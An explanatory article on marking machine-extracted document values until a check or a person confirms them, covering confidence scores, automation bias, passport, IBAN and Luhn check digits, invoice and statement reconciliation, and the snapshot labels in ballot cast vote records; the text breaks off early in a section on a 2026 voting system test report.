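# Marking machine-read values until they are confirmed: labels, checks and human review of extracted data

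## Extracted values, confirmed values and why the difference gets lost

Document data extraction software reads particular values from a picture of a document, such as the total on an invoice or the number in a passport, and writes them into the fields of a database. Border agencies, election offices, police forces, hospitals and accounts departments use it, as do researchers collecting results from published papers. The software makes mistakes, so some organisations mark each value it produces as machine-assisted and keep the mark at least until an automatic check or a person has confirmed the value. Whether this helps depends a good deal on how people behave when a machine has already filled in the form.

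### From a picture to a field

A scan is a grid of coloured dots. The older way to get text out of it is optical character recognition (OCR), in which software finds the regions that contain writing, matches each shape to the character it most resembles, and returns the words with their positions on the page. Another program then has to assign the words to fields, such as putting the number beside "Total due" in the amount field. Developers usually had to train that program on the kind of document it would process.

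Vision-language models, which take in an image and a written instruction and produce text, extract the values in a single step. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, gave two such models pictures of invoices and a list of 19 fields. They asked for the exact printed text of every field present, plus a confidence from 0 to 100. The models needed no special training. Their output is ready to store, but it doesn't show where any value appears on the page.

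Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells extraction software, report in *ExtractBench Pro* that many extraction systems score above 95% on most existing tests. They built 100 deliberately hard documents, and the best system got 61 of them entirely right. The same system averaged 93% on a score for individual values, so a document can be almost completely correct and still contain an error. This makes review awkward, because most checks find no error.

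A confidence score, the software's own estimate of how likely a value is to be right, ought to show where to look. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, works out where the line between accepting and reviewing should fall. Let q be the probability that a value is right, L the loss from a wrong one, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that the value is still wrong afterwards. Immediate acceptance costs (1 − q)L on average and review costs c + rL, so review pays when

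q < 1 − r − c/L.

If an error costs 100 euros, a review costs 2 euros and reviewers leave 5% of values wrong, reviewing a value is worthwhile only when its probability of being correct is below 0.93. This threshold is lower if reviewers leave more values wrong, because review then prevents fewer errors.

The rule requires q to behave like a probability, but the scores that models supply mostly don't. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested three kinds on real invoices: the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text it wrote, the confidence it stated when asked, and the agreement between five repeated runs. The model got 26% of the fields wrong, yet with a cut-off at 50%, nearly all values passed on each score. A model that misreads a smudged figure can still assign its answer a high probability, and repeated runs do not expose an error that recurs every time. Jin and colleagues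 found that a right value scored higher than a wrong one 54% to 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In one case, a model took a document's printing time stamp for its issue date with a stated confidence of 94%.

Jin and colleagues got better scores by adding evidence from outside the model, such as print quality, the field's usual position and a second model's answer. They could then accept 49% to 72% of values automatically while keeping errors among those values to 10% or less. With the models' own scores, they could accept at most 7%. Both studies used small or older models, so their figures may be too pessimistic for the strongest systems of late 2026.

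### How a misread amount disappears

Take an invented table of unpaid invoices:

| Invoice | Supplier | Amount due |
|---|---|---:|
| 4470 | Harrow Paper | 860.00 |
| 4471 | Lindqvist Tools | 12,500.00 |
| 4472 | Osei Catering | 1,940.00 |

A clerk typed the amount from the Harrow Paper invoice, and a colleague checked it against the original. Software read the amounts on the other two invoices. It read the Osei amount correctly, though nobody has checked it. It put the decimal point in the wrong place in the Lindqvist total, which is printed as 1,250.00.

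The table doesn't distinguish these cases. All three amounts are numbers with two decimals, and a payment run will treat them alike. The scans are probably stored in another system, and the import program dropped any confidence score the software produced, because the table has no column for one. An empty cell would have stopped the payment to Lindqvist Tools and sent someone to look for the invoice, which is why Kumar considers a wrong value that goes unnoticed more dangerous than a missing one.

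Two facts have gone missing. One is the value's origin: who or what first produced it. The other is its confirmation status: whether anyone or anything has checked it, by what means and with what result. With both restored, the table looks like this:

| Invoice | Amount due | Origin | Confirmation status |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 4470 | 860.00 | clerk | compared with the paper by a colleague |
| 4471 | 12,500.00 | software | unconfirmed |
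| 4472 | 1,940.00 | software | unconfirmed |

A value's origin never changes. When a reviewer compares 1,940.00 with the Osei invoice and approves it, its status changes but its origin remains "software". If the reviewer replaces 12,500.00 with 1,250.00, the new value has a human origin, and the rejected reading belongs in the provenance record, the stored history of the value.

### A mark that goes or a mark that stays

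The distinction allows two designs. In one, the software's values carry a mark until someone confirms them. This takes little effort and keeps the screen uncluttered, because only values that still need review are marked. But an unmarked value is ambiguous. A person may have typed it, a reviewer may have checked it carefully or confirmed it without looking, or an export to another system may have dropped the mark.

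The alternative is to mark each value's origin permanently and record its confirmation status separately. This takes more storage and more discipline, since every later system has to keep both. People may also stop noticing a label that never goes away, particularly when software produces nearly all the values.

The permanent mark makes it possible to compare the machine's judgements with the reviewer's afterwards. *TASCopilot* (2026) describes an assistant for neutron-scattering research that assigns a status to each fact it extracts from a paper and stores human verdicts separately. People reviewed some of these facts, including 45 that the software had downgraded to "ambiguous". Eighteen of those were correct values for which the software had only failed to cite a source. This count was possible because the verdicts had not overwritten the software's status. The reviewed facts were not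 a random sample, so the count does not give an error rate.

A database that stores origin and status separately can still show a mark only on unconfirmed values, which keeps the reviewers' screen uncluttered. If the database stores only the mark, nobody can recover a value's origin after someone deletes the mark. This is a strong reason to store both facts. Deciding what to show on the screen is harder, because it depends on how people respond to the marks.

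### What "confirmed" can mean

A status of "confirmed" is worth little until it names the check. The word covers three different claims.

The value may match the source, meaning that someone has compared 1,250.00 with the invoice and found the same figure there. Lonkar separates three layers of this match: the characters as printed, the standardised value, and its role in the business. A German invoice might show "1.250,00 EUR". A program has to interpret that as one thousand two hundred and fifty euros, using the right number convention, and then file it as the total rather than, say, the tax. A reviewer who checks only the digits can miss an error in either step.

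The reviewer also has to look in the right place. One of Zhang and colleagues' test documents is a shareholding report followed by several amendments. Page 5 gives a holding as 181,170, but according to a note on page 2, a restatement replaces the earlier tables in full, and the restated table on page 32 gives 164,865. A reviewer who checked an extracted 181,170 against page 5 would find a match and approve the wrong value. If the system had drawn a box around the wrong number, it could mislead the reviewer more than if it had drawn none. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) argues for separate confidence scores for a value and its location, because either can be wrong when the other is right. On documents like those it was trained on, the small model used to find locations was right for 42% of fields at first and 85% after training.

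A second claim is that the value is consistent with other values. A deterministic validator, a fixed rule such as a sum or the check digit in a passport number, can test this without a person. Suppose the Lindqvist invoice lists 1,000.00 net and 250.00 tax. If the software reads the total as 12,500.00, the sum fails and reveals the error. But the sum still works if the software misplaces the decimal point in all three amounts and stores 10,000.00, 2,500.00 and 12,500.00. A failed sum doesn't prove a misreading either, as Lonkar notes, because the supplier may have added up wrongly.

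A format check alone cannot confirm that a value is correct. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared human and machine extraction from ultrasound reports. The language model got 97% of dates right but only 77% of the fields that required choosing between categories. Its mistakes of meaning were correctly formatted, so a format check would pass them.

The last claim is that the value is true of the world, meaning that Lindqvist Tools delivered the goods and the buyer owes 1,250.00 for them. Comparing the value with the page cannot establish this, because a forged invoice, read perfectly, also matches its source and adds up. The evidence has to come from outside the document, from a delivery note or a telephone call. A value can also be true without matching its source. If a model corrects a supplier's misspelt name, the database becomes more accurate but matches the source less well, and an auditor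 who later compares the two will find a discrepancy that nobody recorded. Lonkar's rule that standardising must never silently repair uncertain source text seems right for any field that someone may have to audit.

### Automation bias

The person who confirms a value has usually seen the machine's answer first, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, traces the idea to research on aviation and healthcare. The formal definition includes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong output, as when a reviewer sees an incorrect 12,500.00 and approves it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the software highlights doubtful fields but not the 12,500.00, and the reviewer passes over it.

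Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous medicine on the list. Without alerts, students missed the danger in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8%. When the system gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one, students missed the danger in 78% of cases. They also dropped the safe medicine in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without alerts. The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the on-screen drug reference.

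That is a large effect, but the wider record is mixed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The split has a pattern. Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with expertise, but on tasks foreign to their work. Where experts did something close to their real job, the evidence was much weaker, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. (The survey's breakdown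 of the nine adds up to ten, so the counts are best taken as approximate.)

Experts are also susceptible to this bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a break of at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate in view. Wrong advice led them to overturn initially correct judgements at a rate of about 7%, although the AI's help improved their performance overall. The bias seems real and its size unsettled. Someone who checks invoices all day for an employer falls somewhere between the crowd worker and the pathologist, but none of these studies shows where.

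### The argument for marking

A mark protects against automation bias only if the reviewer notices it, checks the source because of it, finds the error and corrects it. If reviewers notice 90% of marks, open the source for 60% of those, spot 80% of the errors they look at and correct 95% of what they spot, marking leads to the correction of about 41% of wrong values. These figures are invented, but losses would compound across the steps with any plausible figures. Some reviewers would also have checked the source without a mark, so the benefit is only the gain over that baseline. Measuring that gain requires comparing marked values with unmarked ones or planting known errors in the queue.

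*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tests the later steps and is the closest experiment to ordinary data checking. It showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure marked "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The source was on the same screen. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that depended on the rules for what counts as an emission, although those rules were printed at the bottom of the screen. Checking a value against its source is therefore much less reliable for errors of meaning, and a format check doesn't help with those either.

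In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants did, both wrong and right ones. Every figure had a label, so the experiment couldn't test whether the label made anyone look harder.

The step from seeing a mark to checking the source is probably the one most likely to fail. Lyell and colleagues gave their students a plain warning and a reference on the screen, and most still followed the false alerts. They also cite earlier studies in which people viewed all the information they needed and accepted the wrong advice anyway, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

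The chain leaves out unmarked values. If software marks only the fields it classes as doubtful, the mark works much like an alert, and reviewers may assume that unmarked fields are correct. The prescribing students did worse with a system that failed to warn them of a real danger than with no system. Checking invoices is a different task from prescribing, but it carries the same risk. Selective marking could lead reviewers to catch more errors among marked values but fewer among the rest, and an experiment that counted only marked values would show just the improvement.

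## Passports, bank accounts and invoices: what an automatic check can confirm

A deterministic validator is not subject to automation bias, but each of its rules tests only one relation between characters or amounts. Some wrong values therefore pass, and which ones do depends on the rule's arithmetic.

### The passport check digit

The machine-readable zone of a passport is the two lines of capitals and digits at the bottom of the photo page. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the format, requires a check digit after the passport number. The issuing office calculates this digit from the characters in the passport number. Software that reads the passport repeats the calculation and compares its result with the printed digit.

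The rule is in ICAO's *Specifications Common to all MRTDs* (machine-readable travel documents). Digits keep their own value, the letters A to Z count as 10 to 35, and the filler character "<" counts as 0. The program multiplies the values from left to right by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3, 1 and so on, then adds the products. The remainder after dividing by 10 is the check digit. A specimen passport in ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021) has the number L898902C3:

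| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

The products add up to 316, which leaves a remainder of 6, and the specimen's lower line begins L898902C36.

If the software reads the first 8 as a 3, the second product falls from 24 to 9, the sum becomes 301, and the calculated digit is 1 instead of 6, so the check fails. It fails whenever one digit replaces another, because the sum changes by the difference between the two digits times 7, 3 or 1, which is never a multiple of 10.

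The check is less reliable when the software misreads a digit as a letter. If it reads the 0 as an A, the sum rises by 10 to 326 and the remainder is still 6, so L8989A2C3 passes. Few readers would confuse 0 with A, but S counts as 28 and G as 16, so an 8 read as S or a 6 read as G also passes. The rule does detect several more familiar errors: 0 read as O, 1 as I, 2 as Z, 5 as S and 8 as B. If a country uses letters only in fixed positions, a format rule can reject a letter anywhere else.

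Some swaps of neighbouring characters also pass the check. A swap changes the sum by the difference between the characters' values times the difference between their weights, which is 2, 4 or 6. The remainder stays the same if the values differ by a multiple of 5. In the specimen, 2 and C differ by 10, so L89890C23 passes. Dates of birth have their own check digit, calculated by the same rule, and show only the last two digits of the year. If 61 is read as 16, someone born in 1961 could therefore be recorded as born in 2016 without failing the check. A calendar rule catches similar swaps in the day, such as 27 becoming 72, but it can't catch this one because 16 is a valid year.

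The lower line ends with a composite check digit, which covers the passport number, the dates and any personal number, along with their own check digits. It misses the same errors as the individual check digits. The passport number gets the same weights as before, so reading 0 as A again adds a multiple of 10 to the total and goes undetected. Swapping two characters whose values differ by a multiple of 5 also leaves the composite unchanged. No check digit covers nationality, sex or the upper line, which contains the name, so software could read ERIKSSON as ERIKSSOM and every check would still pass.

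Passports with a chip allow a stronger test. The chip holds a digitally signed copy of the data, and a reader can use the machine-readable zone to derive the key that unlocks it. A misread passport number would normally give the wrong key. If the chip unlocks, the software can compare what it read from the printed page with the signed copy.

A correctly read value can still fail a check. ICAO lets countries publish lists of defects in passports they have issued, and a wrongly calculated check digit is one of the recognised defects. A reviewer who changed the number read from such a passport until it passed would introduce an error.

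### Bank accounts and payment cards

An International Bank Account Number (IBAN) has two check digits after its country code. To check the fictitious British IBAN GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, a program moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with its two-digit value, again counting A as 10. The result is 3214282912345698765432161182, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, as every valid IBAN must. If software misreads the last digit of the account number as 7 instead of 2, the remainder becomes 39.

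This rule detects any error in a single digit and any swap of two different neighbouring digits. A swap changes the long number by a power of ten multiplied by 9 times the difference between the digits. The second factor is at most 81, and 97 is prime, so 97 cannot divide the change. The rule misses errors that change the long number by a multiple of 97. For example, replacing the account number 98765432 with 98765335, which is 97 lower, changes two digits and leaves the check digits valid.

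Most payment cards use the Luhn rule. The program doubles every second digit, starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. The rule misses a swap of 09 and 90. It also misses 22 read as 55, because 22 contributes 4 + 2 to the total and 55 contributes 1 + 5, which are both 6.

| Check | One digit replaced by another | Two neighbouring digits swapped | Random wrong number passes |
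|---|---|---|---:|
| Passport | always detected | missed if the digits differ by 5 | about 1 in 10 |
| Luhn | always detected | missed only for 09 and 90 | about 1 in 10 |
| IBAN | always detected | always detected | about 1 in 97 |

Suppose software misreads 2% of numbers and its errors are random. About 1 in 490 of the numbers that pass a modulo-10 check would still be wrong, compared with about 1 in 4,750 for the IBAN check. Real errors aren't random, though. The IBAN check catches every single-digit error, but it also passes any genuine account number read from the wrong part of the page. If an invoice shows both the supplier's account and the buyer's, both numbers pass, so the check can't confirm that the software has picked the one to pay.

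A check also loses much of its value if the software uses it to choose a reading. If a number is smudged, a program might try different readings until one passes. With ten random wrong readings, the chance that at least one passes is about 65% for a modulo-10 check and 10% for an IBAN. The provenance record should therefore show that the program searched for a passing value.

Banks treat the check digits as only part of validation. Swift's *IBAN Plus Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), a guide from the network through which banks exchange payment messages, also calls for checks on the country code, the length and the bank code. Swift keeps a list of bank codes that must not appear in an IBAN, including obsolete codes, codes of banks that have lost their licence, and fictitious codes that companies have used in IBANs they made themselves. A company that uses the wrong bank code can still calculate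 valid check digits for the resulting IBAN. Even copying a real bank code can produce the wrong IBAN, because some codes change when they are put into one. The guide gives the example of a German bank code, 5085 0049, which becomes 5005 0000 inside the IBAN.

Swift also warns that a bank code missing from its main directory isn't necessarily invalid, because some authorities supply incomplete lists. A validator that looks values up in a directory therefore needs a third result besides pass and fail, for values it can neither confirm nor rule out.

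A valid account may still belong to the wrong person. Euro-area banks have had to offer a check of the payee's name since 9 October 2025, and the European Central Bank gives 9 July 2027 as the date for other EU countries. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name matches, and the payee's bank answers "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible". If the answer is "close match", the payer sees the name on the account.

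This check uses evidence from outside the invoice, so it can expose a misread IBAN that belongs to someone else. But a forger who puts their own name and account on an invoice would get a match.

### Sums and running balances

Amounts on an invoice have no check digits, so a validator has to test how they relate to each other. The usual rule is that the net amount plus tax equals the total. This catches the misplaced decimal point in the Lindqvist Tools total, but two errors can cancel each other out. If software reads that invoice's net amount of 1,000.00 as 1,100.00 and its tax of 250.00 as 150.00, the total is still 1,250.00, so the buyer pays the right amount but records the wrong tax.

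The sum also holds if the software swaps the net amount and the tax. A second rule, that the tax must be 25% of the net amount, would expose both errors. Like the sum, it would miss a decimal point misplaced the same way in all three amounts, because their proportions stay the same.

A bank statement is easier to check because it prints a new balance after every transaction. Lonkar gives this invented example, in Indian rupees:

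| Date | Transaction | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| | Opening balance | | 2,450,000 |
| 3 October | Supplier payment | −125,000 | 2,325,000 |
| 8 October | Customer receipt | +286,500 | 2,611,500 |
| 17 October | Bank charges | −1,250 | 2,610,250 |
| 28 October | Payroll | −480,000 | 2,130,250 |

Each balance should equal the previous one plus the transaction. If software drops the minus sign from the payroll payment, the calculated balance is 3,090,250, which is 960,000 too high. The error is twice the payment, which suggests a wrong sign. A misread balance in the middle of the statement makes two rows fail the check, because one row ends with it and the next starts from it. If the software skips the bank charges, the next balance is wrong by 1,250.

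Two wrong transactions can't cancel each other out, because each has its own balance. A wrong amount early in the statement would go undetected only if the software also misread every later balance by the same amount. On the last row, misreading one balance by that amount is enough to hide the error. The check doesn't test dates or descriptions.

The validator must use the balances and totals that appear on the page. If software instead calculates an invoice total from the lines it has found, any line it missed will be missing from both the total and the lines being checked against it. AI Engineer's *Document Understanding and OCR*, a guide for software developers, lists this as a weakness of reconciliation.

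Rounding complicates these checks, since a supplier may round the tax on each line or only on the total. Lonkar wants the validator to follow the rounding rule that applies to the document, with a stated tolerance. But a tolerance of five cents lets through a misreading of up to five cents, so the tolerance should be no wider than the rounding requires.

### The right number in the wrong field

AI Engineer describes an invoice for 220 dollars on which the customer has already paid a 50-dollar deposit, so the balance due is 170 dollars. If software puts 220 in the "balance due" field, the number has been read correctly from the invoice, has the right format and equals the subtotal plus tax. But a customer who pays that amount overpays by 50 dollars.

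Checking that the total minus the deposit equals the balance due might also help, but only if the software has found the deposit. If the program treats a missing deposit as zero, then 220 − 0 = 220 and the check passes. A validator should not run when one of its inputs is missing, unless something on the page shows that the missing amount is zero.

The same problem affects electronic invoices. Peppol, a system for exchanging them, has a rule that the total before tax must equal the sum of the line amounts minus allowances plus charges. AI Engineer points out that this rule compares the supplied fields only with each other, not with a page. If software filled in those fields from a scan, passing the check cannot show that the software assigned the amounts correctly.

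A program can also check whether a value appears in the document. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) tested the model Claude Sonnet 5 on several sets of documents, using OCR text instead of images. On the hardest set, shop receipts, 49.0% of the values it supplied were correct. Values supported by the document's text were correct about 35 percentage points more often than values without that support. The check is therefore useful for deciding what to review, but 220 would also pass because it is on the invoice.

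Once software has found the lower line of a passport's machine-readable zone, it can tell which field each character belongs to by its position. The passport number always occupies the first nine characters, and the date of birth always starts at the fourteenth. Invoices have no such fixed layout, so an arithmetic check on an invoice leaves more to confirm than a check digit on a passport does.

### Keeping the printed text and each result

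Lonkar builds these distinctions into a framework for evaluating software that reads financial documents. This theoretical paper reports no new data and does not test whether the framework reduces errors, so its recommendations depend on the reasoning behind them.

One recommendation is to store the exact text, the standardised (or normalised) value and its role separately. On many statements, brackets mean that an amount is negative. The record for a payroll payment would then contain:

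| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact text | (480,000.00) |
| Normalised value | −480,000.00 |
| Normalisation rule | brackets mean a negative amount |
| Role | debit |

If the normalised value is wrong, a reviewer can see whether the software misread the digits, misinterpreted the brackets or took the amount from the wrong column. The reviewer could not identify the cause if the database stored only 480,000.00.

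Dates also need to be stored with the exact text they were read from. AI Engineer cites a receipt dated 11/12/2022, which Google's software normalised to 11 December because the context was French. On an American receipt, the same text would mean 12 November. If a company finds that it has applied the wrong convention to a thousand receipts, it can recalculate the dates from the stored text instead of going back to the images.

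A passport's machine-readable zone contains values that the issuing office has already normalised. O'CONNOR becomes OCONNOR, because the format allows no apostrophes, and the office shortens names that are too long for the line. If a name reaches the last position of its line, ICAO tells readers to assume that it was shortened, even though some names fit exactly. Software can copy such a name perfectly and still not have the holder's full name.

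Lonkar also wants each validator's result stored separately. Otherwise, a single "validation passed" could mean only that the sum was right, and hide the fact that the software never linked the total to any place on the page.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications*, apply a similar idea to trade. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller whose documents meet certain conditions. Their language model turns those conditions into separate rules, and a deterministic program tests each rule and records the evidence. They note that a correct final decision does not show that anyone examined every requirement. But if the model turns a condition into the wrong rule, the program will still apply it, so the rules themselves need a machine-assisted mark until someone confirms them.

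When a check fails, Lonkar's system sends the reviewer a packet of evidence. For the payroll payment, it contains:

- an image of the amount and its position on the page
- the exact text and the normalised value
- the column the amount came from and the balances around it
- the software's confidence score and the validator's result

The reviewer can confirm the value, correct it or mark the source as ambiguous, and the system keeps the payment out of the accounts until then. This design seems sensible, particularly because it also allows for mistakes in the document itself. The paper leaves it to future experiments to test whether reviewers would use all this evidence.

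### What a run of clean results proves

An organisation might decide to skip human review after finding no errors in a test. Lonkar explains why zero errors in a sample do not mean a zero error rate. If the true error rate is p and the values are independent, the chance of seeing no errors among n values is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

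If the organisation checks 300 values and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the software's error rate is below about 1%. The true rate might be much lower. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, the organisation would need to check about 2,995 values and find no errors.

Even 2,995 values are enough only if the values are independent and people catch every error. Three thousand invoices from one supplier may all have the same layout, so testing them shows little about how the software handles other suppliers. If people catch only 80% of the errors, the required number rises to about 3,744. Lonkar would also requalify the system after any change to the model, its instructions, the image processing or the validators, because the earlier results came from a different system.

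The organisation also has to test critical fields separately. Suppose an overall score gives the correct sign of an amount a weight of 10%. A system that gets every sign wrong and everything else right scores 90%, higher than a system that scores 80% on every measure, including signs. Lonkar proposes setting a maximum error rate for each critical field and rejecting any system whose upper bound on that error rate exceeds the maximum, however high its average score.

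### Which values a validator may clear

A validator can reasonably confirm a value without human review if the evidence comes from something other than the software's own reading, the field's role is certain, and the remaining risk is acceptable for the intended use. A check digit meets the first condition because the issuing office calculated it, but it meets the second only if the format or another check establishes what the number is for.

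| Value | What the validator may do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Passport number and dates | clear | check digits, plus agreement with signed chip data where an error would be serious |
| Supplier's IBAN | clear | check digits, plus agreement with an account already confirmed for that supplier |
| Amounts on a bank statement | clear | unbroken chain of balances read from the page, with the closing balance confirmed elsewhere |
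| Card number | reject only | Luhn check |
| Invoice subtotal, tax and total | reject only | sum and tax rate |
| Balance due | reject only | total minus deposit, with both amounts found on the page |
| Passport holder's name | neither on check digits alone | comparison with the chip or by a person |

Here, to "clear" a value means to accept that it matches its source, whether or not the source is correct, and to "reject" it means to send it to a reviewer. An organisation may still decide to accept small invoices because their figures add up, but it is then accepting a risk and should not mark the amounts as confirmed against the page.

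The stored status should name the check and its result, such as "check digit passed", "sum failed" or "not checked because the deposit is missing", rather than "correct". The four answers banks give about a payee's name are a good model because they distinguish "verification not possible" from "no match". The provenance record also needs the version of the rule, so that the organisation can identify the values that passed under that version if someone later finds a fault in it.

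After the software has reread the Lindqvist total as 1,250.00, the record might show "software" as the origin and "sum passed, tax rate passed, not compared with page" as the status. The accounts department can then see that nobody has looked at the invoice and decide whether 1,250 euros is enough to justify having someone check it.

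## Scanned ballots: keeping the machine's reading beside the human decision

Check digits and sums cannot show what a voter meant by a faint pen stroke, so election offices send doubtful ballots to human adjudicators, who examine the marks and decide how to count them. In the United States, a published data format allows one record to hold both the machine's reading and the adjudicator's decision.

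### From a pen mark to a vote

Voters usually fill in an oval beside a candidate's name. The scanner takes an image of the sheet, finds the ovals and measures how dark each one is. VotingWorks' *Reliably Detectable Marks*, part of the public documentation of an American voting system, gives the default rule that a mark is valid if dark pixels make up more than 7% of the oval. An X or a half-filled oval meets this threshold, but a light dot, a fold through the oval or a short line at its corner doesn't.

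Next, the scanner applies the rules of each contest. A voter who marks two candidates for a single seat has overvoted, and neither candidate gets a vote. A voter who marks fewer candidates than the rules allow has undervoted, but any marks on the ballot still count. The scanner stores the result as a cast vote record, usually one for each sheet, and election computers add up these records.

The darkness of an oval is only indirect evidence of a voter's choice. A voter may rest a pen in an oval without meaning to vote, or circle the oval instead of filling it in, and the scanner can mistake a crease or a smudge for a mark. In a 2015 paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cited the 2008 Minnesota Senate race as one in which people and machines read marks differently.

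The most common reason for adjudication is a write-in vote, meaning a vote for someone whose name isn't printed on the ballot (Wack, Dana and colleagues, *Cast Vote Records Common Data Format Specification*, 2019). Someone has to read the handwriting or decide whether two spellings refer to the same person.

According to VotingWorks' *System Overview*, officials can set a polling-place scanner to hold a ballot with an overvote so that the voter can either cast it anyway or take it back and correct it. Postal voters aren't there to do this, and officials can't ask them what they meant because they must not know whose ballot they are reading.

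### One ballot, three snapshots

NIST published the format that Wack and colleagues describe so that scanners, counting software and audit tools from different companies could exchange records. Election officials and equipment makers helped to design it. A cast vote record can contain several snapshots, each showing the voter's selections at one stage. The main text defines three types:

- **original**: the marks as scanned, before any contest rules
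- **interpreted**: the selections after software has applied the contest rules
- **modified**: the selections after adjudicators have made changes

This example uses an invented ballot with three contests. The voter filled in the oval for Ada Brandt as mayor, drew a thin stroke in the oval for Ines Marlow as treasurer, and wrote in Dana Ruiz as clerk.

| Contest | Original | Interpreted | Modified |
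|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | Brandt: mark present, 61% dark | vote for Brandt | vote for Brandt |
| Treasurer | Marlow: mark unknown, 5% dark | undecided | vote for Marlow |
| Clerk | write-in: mark present, 48% dark | candidate not identified | vote for Ruiz |

One field in the record shows whether an oval contains a mark. It can be "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the specification assigns "unknown" to marginal marks such as the stroke for Marlow. A second field shows whether the mark should count as a vote. For the write-in, the first field is "yes" and the second is "unknown", because the voter clearly filled in the oval but nobody has read the name. Without "unknown", the scanner would have to record Marlow's stroke as a vote or a blank, and either would look as certain as the vote for Brandt.

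The scanner then applies the contest rules and creates the interpreted snapshot. Brandt's vote is ready to count, but the other two contests need a person to review them, so the snapshot is marked "needs-adjudication".

An adjudicator, Rosa Castellan, opens the ballot image. The cast vote record can contain this image or its location, as well as a hash, a code calculated from the image file that would change if anyone altered the file. Castellan decides that the stroke is deliberate and that the handwritten name is Dana Ruiz, an eligible candidate. The software saves a modified snapshot with Castellan's name, the time and a short explanation.

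Every record has a pointer to the snapshot that currently counts. The software moves this pointer from the interpreted snapshot to the modified one, so the ballot enters the totals once, with Castellan's decisions. The original reading stays in the record, which still shows what the machine read after a person has reviewed it. If someone challenges the treasurer's race, officials can see that the oval was 5% dark and that Castellan counted the stroke as a vote. They can also check whether adjudicators treated faint marks for Marlow and her opponent the same way.

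The format makes the adjudicator's name and the time optional, so a valid file can contain a human decision without showing who made it or when. The snapshot type also labels the whole record, so Brandt's vote appears in the modified snapshot even though Castellan had no reason to check it. Software can give individual marks the status "adjudicated" to show which ones a person has judged, but the format doesn't require this.

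### A label with two meanings

A table later in the specification swaps two of the definitions:

| Snapshot type | Main text | Table of permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| original | as scanned | as scanned |
| interpreted | contest rules applied | adjudicated |
| modified | adjudicated | contest rules applied |

The web version, NIST's *Cast Vote Records Common Data Format Specification Version 1* (2020), has the same contradiction. Its table defines "interpreted" as adjudicated, while its description of snapshots gives that meaning to "modified". The PDF adds a worked example in which a named adjudicator decides that a mark came from a resting pen. The resulting snapshot is labeled "interpreted", which matches the table but contradicts the main text.

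According to the PDF's change log, the editors reordered the values in these tables in March 2020, which may have left some descriptions beside the wrong names. That wouldn't explain the worked example, though. In May 2017, a participant on NIST's *vvsg-cvr* mailing list had already agreed that the descriptions of such values needed tightening. NIST keeps a copy with minor documentation corrections in its software repository, but even if that copy resolves the contradiction, it can't change files and programs based on the other versions.

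This label doesn't affect the vote count, because the pointer identifies the snapshot to count, but it can affect statistics about human review. Suppose a county scans 40,000 ballots and people adjudicate 1,200 of them. If the county's software labels the scanner's result "modified", an analyst who follows the main text will conclude that people adjudicated all 40,000. An automatic format check would find nothing wrong, since the format permits both words.

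This could happen with real files. VotingWorks' *Cast Vote Records* describes a system in which the record of a hand-marked ballot has an "original" and a "modified" snapshot but no "interpreted" one. The modified snapshot contains the marks the scanner accepted, before any human review. This usage agrees with the table, and someone who knew only the main text would misread it.

Labels such as "contest rules applied" and "adjudicated by a person" would be safer because they describe what happened. In existing files, an analyst should look for an adjudicator's name or an "adjudicated" status before treating a snapshot as a human decision.

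### How unconfirmed marks enter the totals

*VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (2026), published by the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), covers a system whose scanners classify every mark as valid or invalid. At the default threshold, the scanners classify Marlow's stroke as invalid, and the record has "no" where the NIST format would allow "unknown".

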